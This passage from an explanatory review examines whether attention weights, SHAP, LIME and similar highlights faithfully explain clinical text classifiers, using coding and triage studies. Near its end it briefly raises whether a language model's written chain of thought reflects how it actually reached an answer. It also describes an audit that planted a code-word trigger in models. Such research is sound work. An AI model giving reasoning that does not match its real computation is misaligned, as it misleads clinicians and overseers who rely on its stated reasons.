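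Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran stricter tests, including two on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia. Making all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, but for a news task only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news tasks because attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions if the model performs about as well with equal weights.

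Next they successfully trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. For diabetes, the new model had the same F1 score as the original and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average, but its attention differed by 0.409 out of a possible 0.693. Attention was still harder to alter than the text-by-text changes had suggested.

Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. For diabetes, the network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.503 with weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. This result does not hold in every case, because for anaemia the network scored almost the same with the original weights (0.931) as with the altered ones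 (0.932).

Learned attention is not arbitrary and can help a reader find relevant words. But models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, so a highlighted word does not prove that the model depended on it.

### How far the debate applies to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the networks in this debate had a single attention layer. Transformers have many, so we can't apply the 2019 figures to them. The concern about mixed information also applies to transformers, probably more strongly, because every layer mixes information from the tokens again.

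*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation of transformer outputs and argues that the formal arguments against it are incorrect. It isolates the part of the attention matrices that affects the output, called "efficient attention", and reports that this part provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that require context. The defence covers only this part, not the raw weights that a typical display shows. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate.

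Developers can test any set of scores directly without waiting for the theory. For example, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) masks the tokens that an attention-based method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes.

### The deletion curve

Deleting only the top word gives a crude test, so researchers usually delete the words one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and record the output each time. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop:

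AOPC = (1/K) · Σ_i [ P(x) − P(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

*P(x)* is the model's output for the full note, *x⁽ⁱ⁾* is the note without its *i* highest-ranked words, and *K* is the number of steps. A higher value means that the words ranked near the top strongly affect the model's output.

The toy note with "no", "fever" and "infiltrate" scores 0.40. Shapley values rank "infiltrate" first, "fever" second and "no" last. Deleting "infiltrate" lowers the output to 0.10, and it stays there after "fever" and then "no" are deleted too. All three outputs are 0.30 below the original score, so the AOPC is 0.30. If a method ranked "no" first, "infiltrate" second and "fever" last, the outputs would be 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, and the AOPC would be −0.13. These are the best and worst possible AOPCs for this note.

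Zhou and colleagues applied this test to their classifier of medical research abstracts. They chose 200 abstracts evenly across the range of predicted probabilities, so the sample included many difficult cases, and the model classified 70.5% of the 200 correctly. They adapted the formula because some tokens lower the predicted probability that a study is rigorous. They deleted positive and negative tokens in separate runs, counted a rise in probability as a success when they deleted negative tokens, and averaged over all steps.

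They also tested whether a general language model could serve as an attribution method. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, could request the classifier's output for any masked version of an abstract. It masked each token alone, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, and finally scored every token. It received only the tokens' position numbers in one version of the test, and also the tokens themselves and the criteria for a rigorous study in the other.

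| Method | AOPC, all tokens (95% interval) | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, partition method | 0.222 (0.200 to 0.244) | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247) | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, position numbers only | 0.025 (0.012 to 0.038) | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens and criteria | 0.029 (0.014 to 0.043) | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did poorly, and its scores barely correlated with those of the other methods. It treated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the criteria and to both other methods. Reversing the signs of its scores made the results worse, so it had not simply swapped positive and negative. Each explanation cost about one US dollar.

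Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's limited ability to combine the masking results. That seems right, because the opening round had already produced everything needed to calculate leave-one-out scores with a few lines of code. The result provides little evidence about how the much stronger models of late 2026, or a model that writes and runs such code, would perform. It also concerns a language model explaining a different model, not a model giving written reasons for its own answers.

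### Equal test scores, different highlights

SHAP and integrated gradients had almost the same AOPC, although the correlation between their token scores was only 0.367. Kendall's τ between their token rankings was even lower, at 0.192. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods ranked about 60% of token pairs in the same order.

One reason is that the AOPC depends only on the order in which a method ranks the words. Leave-one-out and Shapley values rank the three words of the toy note identically, so both get an AOPC of 0.30. But leave-one-out gives "fever" 0 and Shapley values give it +0.25, so only the Shapley values would colour the word. That difference would mislead a clinician, but it doesn't change the AOPC.

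Two methods can rank different words first and still produce identical deletion curves. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to its output if a note contains "infiltrate", "consolidation" or both. For a note that contains both, one method ranks "infiltrate" first and "consolidation" second, and another method reverses them. With either ranking, deleting the first word changes nothing, and deleting the second lowers the output by 0.30.

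Length also plays a part, since the abstracts averaged about 400 tokens. If a dozen tokens determined the output, the order of the others would hardly affect the curve but would dominate a rank correlation. The rank correlations were lower than the ordinary correlation, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Finally, the methods measure different things. Integrated gradients compared each abstract with a sequence of padding, while SHAP compared versions of it with masked chunks. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalize from such cases in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concluding that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their assumptions about absence, baseline,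 path and perturbation. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the differences in those assumptions.

This makes it hard to interpret studies that only count disagreements. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news by topic. For each pair of methods, they counted how many of the top 11 words appeared in the same position in both lists. For most pairs, the share was below 10%. This measure is very strict, because one extra word at the top of a list can push the other ten down a place, leaving two lists with ten words in common but none in the same position. Two of the gradient methods shared 61% of their top words when position did not count.

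Still, 21 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had met such disagreements between explanation methods at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule for resolving them, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve them.

Explanation methods show similar disagreement on medical text. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods. The mean Jaccard index, the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. Agreement was highest for an abstract about cancer (0.33) and lowest for one from a vague "general" category (0.17), a category the model identified correctly only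 6% of the time.

They suggest that disagreement could warn that a prediction is unreliable, but the comparison used one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five correctly. Agreement doesn't establish faithfulness either, since several methods gave the denied "fever" in the toy note the same misleading score.

### LIME on kidney-stone summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in hospital notes. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, trained a transformer to predict whether each stay was longer than the median, and explained its predictions with LIME. The paper does not report the model's accuracy, which matters because 467 notes are very few for training.

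Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's top ten tokens one at a time from 20 notes. The model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Deleting random tokens lowered it more gradually. They conclude that a few tokens drive the prediction and that readers may give too much weight to the rest of the list.

The advice about long lists is sound, but the curve may flatten either because the model used only a few words or because LIME ranked the others badly and missed some that mattered. The gradual decline under random deletion makes the second possibility worth checking, which a developer could do by individually deleting words that LIME left out.

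They also counted which tokens appeared most often in the top ten, and these included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out stopwords and symbols, words such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" ranked highest. They regard the remaining words as more plausible and argue that the removed tokens often score highly because of their frequency or position, not their meaning.

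This inference goes too far because filtering out "no" discards negation, as it did in the toy note. The other tokens may also affect the model's predictions, even if they should not. The underscores in MIMIC replace identifiers, and a longer stay may produce more of them. "Your" probably comes from the patient instructions at the end of the summary, which may be longer after a complicated stay. If the model had learned such shortcuts, LIME's highlighting would be correct, and filtering would hide the most important finding. Miok and colleagues warn that filtering can discard meaningful phrases, but the larger risk is that it makes an unsound model look sensible. Deleting only the underscores from every note and running the model again would show whether they affect its predictions.

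In their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues used an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain. LIME made 500 versions of the note with random words removed, and 86 of them (17.2%) scored above 0.75 for a long stay. One of these scored 0.778 even though it no longer mentioned her shortness of breath or raised troponin. They argue that this reveals a fundamental flaw in methods that perturb the text.

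The experiment reveals at least as much about the model as about LIME. A classifier returns a probability for any input, including nonsense. A bag-of-words regression does not use grammar, so it would score many broken notes as confidently as intact ones, and LIME could still describe it accurately. Broken text becomes a problem for LIME when the model treats it differently from real notes, because the explanation then describes behaviour that no patient's record would trigger. The paper does not give the intact note's score, so we cannot tell whether this happened. If that score was 0.80, most of the deletions reduced the model's confidence, as one would hope. The note was also about chest pain, while the model was trained only on patients with kidney stones.

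A possible remedy is to let LIME vary only keywords and clinical terms. *TT-XAI* (2025) tried this on 20 patients with long stays, and the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.742 to 0.668. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. A method that varies only clinical terms also cannot show that a model relies on underscores.

### Weaknesses of the deletion test

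The broken text left by deleting words affects both the explanation and the test of that explanation. When the model's output falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to text unlike anything in its training data. Comparing the result with random deletions helps, but does not fully separate these two causes.

Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter test called remove and retrain. The developer masks the highest-scored words throughout the training data, trains a new model, and checks whether its accuracy falls further than after random masking. Masked text resembles the new model's training data, unlike the original model's. However, each test requires a full training run. The new model may also learn to use other words that carry the same information, and the test would then underrate words that the original model used.

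*Double Trouble* (2021) found a serious flaw in the alternative of filling the gaps with natural words. If a language model can predict a deleted word from its neighbours, it puts the same word back. The output of the model being explained then does not change, and the word gets a score near zero however important it is. In a phrase such as "fever and chills", either word might disappear from the explanation.

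Another difficulty is that AOPC values are not comparable between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that add up four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every feature is 1, both models return 1.0, and the correct explanation of each is its list of weights. Deleting the features of f₁ one at a time, from the largest weight down, produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are fully correct, but f₂ gets the higher average because it relies on fewer features.

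Real language models differ even more. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest value that any ranking could reach was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such values across models. Their solution is to rescale each value between the lowest and highest possible for that model and text:

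NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within one model. SHAP and integrated gradients explained the same classifier, so the comparison between them is sound. But the figure of 0.22 alone does not show whether they did well or badly.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The approximate search needs about *B* · *N*² runs of the model, where *N* is the number of tokens and *B*, the number of orderings it keeps at each step, was usually 5. The average MIMIC-III discharge summary has 2,740 tokens, so it would need about 38 million runs.

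A full deletion curve also understates ranking errors in long notes. Suppose one word determines the output and a method ranks it third. The first two deletions cause no drop, so the method scores 80% of the best possible value on a 10-word note but 99.8% on a 1,000-word note. For clinical notes, a curve that stops after the number of words the display highlights is more informative.

Measuring the output in probability or log-odds can also change the result. Falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and from 0.50 to 0.46 are both 0.04 in probability, but they are 1.65 and 0.16 in log-odds. On the probability scale, a very confident model may therefore seem unaffected by a deletion that removed much of its evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports both scales for a small model that judges whether clinical cases are emergencies and whose probabilities cluster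 near 0 and 1.

The same study found that the best method depended on the version of the test. LIME did best when the researchers deleted the top words, while a variant of SHAP did best when they kept only the top words. The model was also more confident with only those words than with the full case description, apparently because neutral sentences had diluted the evidence. A developer who reports a single deletion score can therefore, deliberately or not, report the version that favours a preferred method.

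Sarpong and Commey also describe a check that doesn't require deleting words. The developer replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the highlights hardly change, they cannot reflect what the model learned. A correct explanation must pass this check, but an explanation that passes can still be wrong.

### Repeated runs and retrained models

An explanation is unreliable if it changes while the model and the text stay the same. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) ran Kernel SHAP twice on the same review with the same model, changing only the random seed that selects the samples. The two runs highlighted clearly different words. Miok and colleagues list this instability among LIME's problems but do not measure it. Fixing the seed makes the highlights repeatable, but it hides the sampling error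 without reducing it. Using more samples reduces the error, and integrated gradients involves no sampling.

Training starts from random numbers and processes the data in random order, so two runs on the same notes produce different models, and their explanations can differ too. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained a French transformer many times to separate news from opinion articles. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but their LRP explanations varied. A simpler model based on linguistic features always gave the same explanation but was slightly less accurate. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had already found that attention and gradients vary between training runs, including on a diabetes dataset.

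In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 models per task that differed only in their random seed. They kept the models with equivalent accuracy and used only texts on which all of these models agreed. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average of the others. When one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James", the explanations were almost identical. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although every model still classified every text correctly.

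Those texts belonged to their class because "John" was missing, and methods that highlight words in a text cannot highlight a missing word. Clinical predictions often depend on absence. LIME could point to the absence of "infarct" in Dafrallah and Akhloufi's readmission model because the model's features recorded absence, but a transformer that reads the note has no token for a missing word. The highlights on a low-risk patient's note may therefore be among the least stable.

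Words that carry overlapping information are another source of instability, because which word ranks higher can depend on the training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its evidence for language models is preliminary and comes from a test of ten sentences. Across five training runs on film reviews, the order of attention scores was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, although the overall rankings remained very similar, with a correlation of about 0.96. Copied text and near-synonyms could make the problem worse in hospital records, which the study did not test.

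Explanations that differ between retrained models can still be faithful. Two models can reach the same answer from different words, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. But because of this variation, one model's highlights cannot be treated as a discovery about the disease, and a hospital cannot assume that checks on last year's model apply to this year's version, even if the accuracy is the same.

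Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens may make explanations more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) compared explanations from models that differed only in their random starting point, and found sentence scores more consistent in 8 of 12 comparisons. For one model of film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases. Highlighting whole sentences would also keep "no" next to "fever", but it would lose detail. If the sentence is "no fever, but new infiltrate in the left lung", the reader cannot tell which finding raised the score.

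## Do highlighted words match what clinicians count as evidence?

A highlight that passes a faithfulness test may still seem implausible to an expert. Most research on plausibility concerns medical coding, because coders must be able to justify each code with a passage from the record, and researchers can compare the model's highlights with that passage. They can't do the same for readmission predictions, because nothing in a discharge note proves that the patient will come back.

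### One physician, 100 codes

The best-known early ratings come from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, the 2018 paper that introduced CAML. This network gives each code its own attention weights, so the codes for pneumonia and diabetes can draw on different parts of the same note. Its developers randomly sampled 100 predicted codes from MIMIC-III. For each code, four systems each picked the four consecutive words that mattered most, and the developers added five words on either side to make a 14-word snippet. A physician read the code, its description and the four snippets without knowing which system had produced each one. He marked every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark especially good ones as highly informative.

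| System | How it picked the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matching | Words most similar to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| CAML | Highest attention weight for the code | 46 | 22 |
| Bag-of-words regression | Largest sum of word weights | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | Words that contributed most to the score | 36 | 13 |

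Description matching is a text search that doesn't use a model's prediction, yet the physician accepted its snippets about as often as CAML's. It had an advantage, because the developers left out cases in which the note and the description had no words in common, about 12% of all pairs of notes and codes in the test set. But the result still shows that a snippet can convince a physician without containing any information about how a model works.

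The search also made mistakes that a physician would notice. For the systolic heart failure code, it picked a passage saying that the systolic pressure in the pulmonary artery was normal. CAML picked a passage about the heart valves. The physician accepted only the regression's snippet, which mentioned systolic dysfunction on a recent echocardiogram.

With 100 codes, the 95% interval around CAML's 46 runs from about 36 to 56, so the order of the top three systems is uncertain. There was only one rater, so we can't tell how much the results depend on his personal standard. He was a physician, not a coder, and may have accepted passages that coding rules would not allow. If some of the 100 predicted codes were wrong, no snippet could have justified them, so a low rating might be due to a wrong code rather than poor highlighting.

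### A classifier in place of the physician

Three years later, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) returned to these ratings in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. They had trained a proxy, or global surrogate, for a variant of CAML. The proxy consisted of 8,922 linear regressions, one per code, that predicted the variant's outputs from word counts. On new notes, its outputs correlated at 0.79 with the variant's. As with any surrogate, similar outputs do not show that the two models rely on the same evidence.

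To test plausibility, the researchers wanted to compare the proxy's snippets with the ones the physician had rated, but the surviving file no longer recorded which system had produced each snippet. They reran the old systems and assigned each snippet to the system that now scored it highest. This changed CAML's count from 46 to 54 and the count for the network without attention from 36 to 46.

They then trained a classifier to predict the physician's verdict from the snippet and the code's description. It was right for 67.2% of unseen snippets, but only 60.6% when training also excluded the other snippets for the same case. The physician had rejected about 58% of the snippets, so a program that rejected all of them would have been nearly as accurate as the classifier in the second test.

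This classifier labeled 65 of the proxy's 99 snippets informative, compared with 48 for the CAML variant and 44 for CAML itself. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues accounted for the classifier's uncertainty, the intervals overlapped widely, at 39 to 59 for the proxy and 34 to 52 for the variant. In the stricter of their two checks on the original snippets, the classifier ranked the network without attention first and description matching last, the reverse of the physician's published ratings. No physician rated the proxy's snippets, so the score of 65 is weak evidence that they are more plausible.

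Other studies recruited more people. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) compared raters with and without coding expertise. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, Kim and Deng (2022) concluded that a coding system still needed professional coders, even though it predicted codes more accurately than they did.

### Evidence marked by professional coders

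Ratings apply only to the snippets that the raters saw, so every new system needs new ratings. Marking the evidence in the records themselves avoids this. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to mark the evidence in 302 MIMIC-III admissions and published the result as *MDACE*, the first public dataset of its kind.

Two coders who specialised in inpatient coding marked sufficient evidence, meaning as much as they needed to justify each code. Coders normally stop there to save time. Two others, who specialised in billing for clinicians' services, marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. The second pair finished only 52 of the admissions and marked an average of 107 spans per admission, compared with 13 for the first pair. The average span in both sets is about two tokens long.

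A model's score depends on which of the two standards is used. Suppose a note mentions hypertension four times, a coder marks the first mention as sufficient, and the model highlights the third. A comparison by position counts this as an error, although the third mention may be equally good evidence. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared the words regardless of position, but then "hr" counts as correct evidence about the heart rate even where it means "hour".

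The coders often disagreed at first. When each pair independently marked the same three charts, agreement was moderate for sufficient evidence and low for complete evidence. Some differences were trivial, such as marking the same finding in different places, and one coder lacked experience. After the coders discussed their differences, they agreed almost perfectly. The final marks are therefore a negotiated standard, and two coders working separately would not reproduce them.

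The inpatient coders also found support for only 45% of the codes that MIMIC lists for these admissions. Many records lacked the operative notes needed to justify procedure codes, and coding rules had probably changed since the original coding. Models still learn from the unsupported codes. When the text contains no direct evidence for a code, a model can predict it only from indirect signs, and a faithful explanation would have to highlight those signs.

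### Training a model to highlight the right words

Marked evidence can also serve as training material. Cheng and colleagues added a second term to the usual training error:

L = L_codes + λ · KL(a, e)

*L_codes* measures errors in the predicted codes. *KL* measures how far the attention weights *a* are from the coders' marks *e*, and λ sets how much that difference counts. They tested the method on EffectiveCAN, a convolutional network, and used F1 scores out of 100 to compare the highlighted text with the marked text in discharge summaries.

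| Model | Tokens | Tokens, any position | Exact spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, ordinary attention | 21.4 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| EffectiveCAN, ordinary attention | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| EffectiveCAN, attention trained on the marks | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 |

CAML's scores are averages of three training runs, one of which did far better than the others, so its plausibility depends partly on chance. In a sample of 50 highlights from the model trained on the marks, 30 of 33 one-word spans were exactly right, but only 3 of 17 longer ones were. The model often highlighted only part of a phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease", though a coder would still find the right place.

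This training improved the highlights but not the coding. In a separate comparison, adding the marks from 242 admissions raised the F1 score for evidence from 32.0 to 36.8, while the score for codes stayed at about 58. More plausible attention is not necessarily more faithful, because, as the attention debate showed, very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions. Only a faithfulness test can show whether the model learned to rely on the right passage or its attention moved there without much effect on what determines the code.

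Marks are also expensive, and every new version of a code system needs new ones. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, tried to do without them by making the model itself less dependent on irrelevant words. They tested three kinds of robustness training:

1. Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty for the size of the gradient, L + λ‖∇L‖. A small gradient means that slight changes to the token embeddings hardly affect the error, which encourages the model to rely on fewer words.
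2. Projected gradient descent searches for the small disturbance δ of the embeddings that increases the error most. The model then trains on the original and the disturbed note together, L(x) + λL(x + δ).
3. Token masking hides about 90% of the input while keeping the predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The model then learns to give the same codes with and without the hidden part.

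They also introduced AttInGrad, after noticing that attention and gradients often failed on different tokens. For each token *t* and code *j*, AttInGrad multiplies the two:

score = a_jt · ‖x_t ⊙ ∂f_j/∂x_t‖

Here *a* is the attention weight, and the second factor, the gradient score, is the size of the gradient times the input. Suppose "and" has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.02, "ward" has 0.01 and 0.60, and "hypertension" has 0.20 and 0.50. The products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.10, so only "hypertension", which both methods rank fairly high, stands out.

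Neither factor can be negative, so AttInGrad can't show that a word counts against a code. In the toy note where the patient has no fever, "no" has a gradient score of −0.50 and "infiltrate" has +0.30. If both words had equal attention weights, AttInGrad would highlight "no" more strongly than "infiltrate", and a reader would take both as evidence for pneumonia.

Edin and colleagues report that robustness training made explanations more plausible, and that AttInGrad was substantially more plausible and more faithful than earlier methods. Together, the two matched or exceeded a model trained on the coders' marks. They also note that no earlier study of explainable coding had tested faithfulness. However, *The Anatomy of Evidence* points out that they still used marked evidence to set the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

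Robustness training has an advantage over training on marks. If a model stops relying on irrelevant words, a faithful explanation of it becomes more plausible without anyone adjusting the explanation. But the training only discourages reliance on fragile signals, so the model could still use a medically unsound one, such as a phrase in a ward's template that reliably goes with a diagnosis.

### Near misses and disagreements between coders

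F1 scores give little idea of what a coder would see on the screen. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) therefore sorted the highlights by how close they came to the coders' marks. It compared two models from the robustness study on 61 discharge summaries with 586 test cases. One model was trained on marked evidence and the other with input gradient regularisation. AttInGrad produced the highlights for both.

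The model trained on marks did better, highlighting at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much less common and mostly involved well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". One correct token may be enough for a coder who only needs to find the right sentence.

Some of the apparent misses were not wrong. Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, compared the highlighted and marked words in cases without overlap. They judged the meaning to be the same in 46% of these cases for the model trained on marks and in 53% for the other model. Counting these as correct would bring the better model to about 90%. That is probably too generous, because the raters looked only at the words and not at their context, so they would have accepted "hypertension" even in a sentence about the patient's mother.

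The test also covers different codes from those a coder would see in real use. It includes codes that the model failed to predict. The better model predicted only 374 of the 586, so a coder would never see the explanations for the other 212. The test leaves out wrongly predicted codes because the coders had marked no evidence for them, though a convincing highlight could do the most harm when the code is wrong. The paper recommends that researchers at least report how many wrongly predicted codes there are.

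A few errors had simple causes. Both models missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" because its capital letters caused it to be split into nine pieces. Whether others are errors depends on what counts as evidence. For hypertension, the highlights sometimes included "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs, and for shingles they included the antiviral drug acyclovir. A doctor may see acyclovir as a useful clue, but a coder can't infer a diagnosis from a prescription. Timing also matters, because a drug the patient was already taking may point to an existing illness, whereas one prescribed after the diagnosis is a consequence of it.

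Even the coders' marks overlapped less than expected. *The Anatomy of Evidence* compared marks made on the same notes by two pairs of coders, one marking sufficient evidence and the other marking all of it. The first pair's marks should lie inside the second's, but they did for only 55 (17%) of the 331 codes that both pairs had assigned. The check was strict, and the pairs worked under different coding rules, so they may have disagreed less about the medicine than this suggests. Still, no model could match both sets of marks, and any plausibility score partly reflects the habits of the people who marked the evidence.

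### Misleading cues in triage notes

Researchers can also write the notes themselves, so that the evidence is known in advance. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) did this for emergency triage. A program assembled 300 short case descriptions from templates. Each contained one or two sentences with real warning signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, and two neutral sentences about the patient's background. A third of the descriptions also contained an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, such as one saying that a relative insists the patient be seen first.

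For each case, the audit took as many top-ranked words as there were words in the real warning signs, and counted where they fell. Four attribution methods placed 48% to 56% of these top words in the warning signs, compared with about 33% for a random ranking. In cases with a misleading sentence, they placed 12% to 19% in that sentence, compared with about 25% at random. The highlights favoured the real warning signs, but about half of the top words lay outside them. A perfect score may be unrealistic, since even a sentence about a seizure contains words such as "has" and "for".

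These figures cover only the correct predictions of a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, which chose the right triage level in only 64% of cases. This restriction keeps classification errors out of the comparison, but it also excludes cases where the misleading sentence may have caused the error. In those cases, a faithful explanation should highlight the misleading sentence, and the test would count this as a failure. No clinician judged the highlights, and template sentences are much tidier than hospital notes.

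In one example, a 23-year-old woman had been having a seizure for over five minutes and was in shock, and the model correctly put her in the most urgent category. Kernel SHAP scored "seizing" highest (+0.27), followed by "emergency" (+0.22). "Emergency" came from the statement that she had arrived at the emergency department, which describes her location rather than how ill she was. The model may have been using the word as a shortcut. But deleting "emergency" alone lowered the probability by only 0.03, so its high score may instead come from the partial notes that SHAP creates, in which most of the other words are missing. A clinician can see that the word is poor evidence but can't tell which of these explanations is right.

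### What a clinician's check can establish

Faithfulness and plausibility can occur in any combination:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The display highlights "infiltrate" for pneumonia, and the model relied on that word. | The display highlights "discussed with family" for readmission, because the model relies on a line in one ward's template. |
| **Unfaithful** | The display highlights "hypertension" for the hypertension code, but the model relied on the name of a drug. | The display highlights "and" for a wound infection, but the model relied on the words around it. |

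A clinician who reads a highlighted note can usually tell which column it belongs in, but not which row.

A highlight may look wrong because the explanation is unfaithful, as with "and", because the model is using a shortcut, as with the template line, or because the clinician has overlooked a real signal. In the sparse regression for heart failure patients, a low lymphocyte percentage was among the strongest predictors of readmission. A doctor expecting findings about the heart might dismiss it as an error, although it could be a sign of poor health.

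A deletion test that also removes copies of the highlighted words elsewhere in the note can help distinguish these possibilities. If the output changes clearly, the model probably depends on those words, however odd they look. In an extreme case from the triage audit, researchers instructed models to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet". When the models followed a rule with a single code word, all four methods correctly ranked that word first, even though a clinician would have called the highlight absurd.

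Deleting words from a note can't distinguish a shortcut from a real signal, because the model uses both. Telling them apart requires data on other patients. A line from one ward's template should stop predicting readmission on wards that don't use the template, whereas a real sign of illness should still predict it in other hospitals. Clinicians can identify which patterns to investigate, but their judgement alone can't establish which are shortcuts.

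A highlight that looks right can mislead more easily than one that looks wrong, because nothing prompts anyone to investigate it. In the CAML ratings, the physician accepted 46 snippets chosen by attention and 48 chosen by a search that used no model. Because the counts were so close, the physician's approval in that comparison did not indicate whether a snippet reflected a model's computation.

How much faithfulness matters depends on the task. If the model highlights "patient has essential hypertension" but predicted the code from a drug name, the highlight is unfaithful. It can still be useful to a coder, because the passage justifies the code by itself. Faithfulness becomes important when the hospital wants to know whether the model will also be right for the next patient, who may take the same drug for heart failure.

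When a model predicts readmission or death, a clinician cannot confirm the prediction by agreeing with the highlighted words. "Infarct" is a sensible reason to expect a poor outcome, but many patients with an infarct do well. If the explanation is also unfaithful, the clinician has checked a reason that the model did not use.

Even in coding, a highlighted line can seem to support a code that the rest of the record contradicts. For example, the line may read "possible pneumonia", while a note written two days later rules pneumonia out. A clinician who reads only the highlighted line would find the code plausible and wrongly accept it.

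## Can a large language model explain its own clinical answers?

A coding model chooses from a fixed list, so each highlight can refer to the score of one label. A large language model that answers a question about a record writes free text, and each token *y* depends on the record *x* and on the tokens before it:

log P(answer) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

A token attribution could explain any term in this sum, so an answer of 100 tokens has 100 possible explanations. Many would be useless to a clinician. For example, once the model has written "myocardial", it predicts "infarction" mostly from that word and hardly at all from the note. Attributing the whole sum gives a single explanation, but it explains only the exact wording. The model gives "no fever" and "afebrile" different probabilities, even though they mean the same to a doctor.

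Unlike a classifier, a language model can write a reason for its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) noted that such self-explanations convince people, but that it was unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour accurately. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that this depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

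### Reasoning, justification and citation

A model can write its reasoning before the answer, justify the answer afterwards, or cite passages from the patient's record. Each kind of explanation must meet a different standard to be faithful.

Reasoning before the answer is called a chain of thought. It can influence the answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful one:

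- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so changing it can change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the written steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the question.
- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical factor, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps are valid reasoning.

An explanation's soundness is better judged separately from its faithfulness. As Barez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful account of that reasoning would be unsound.

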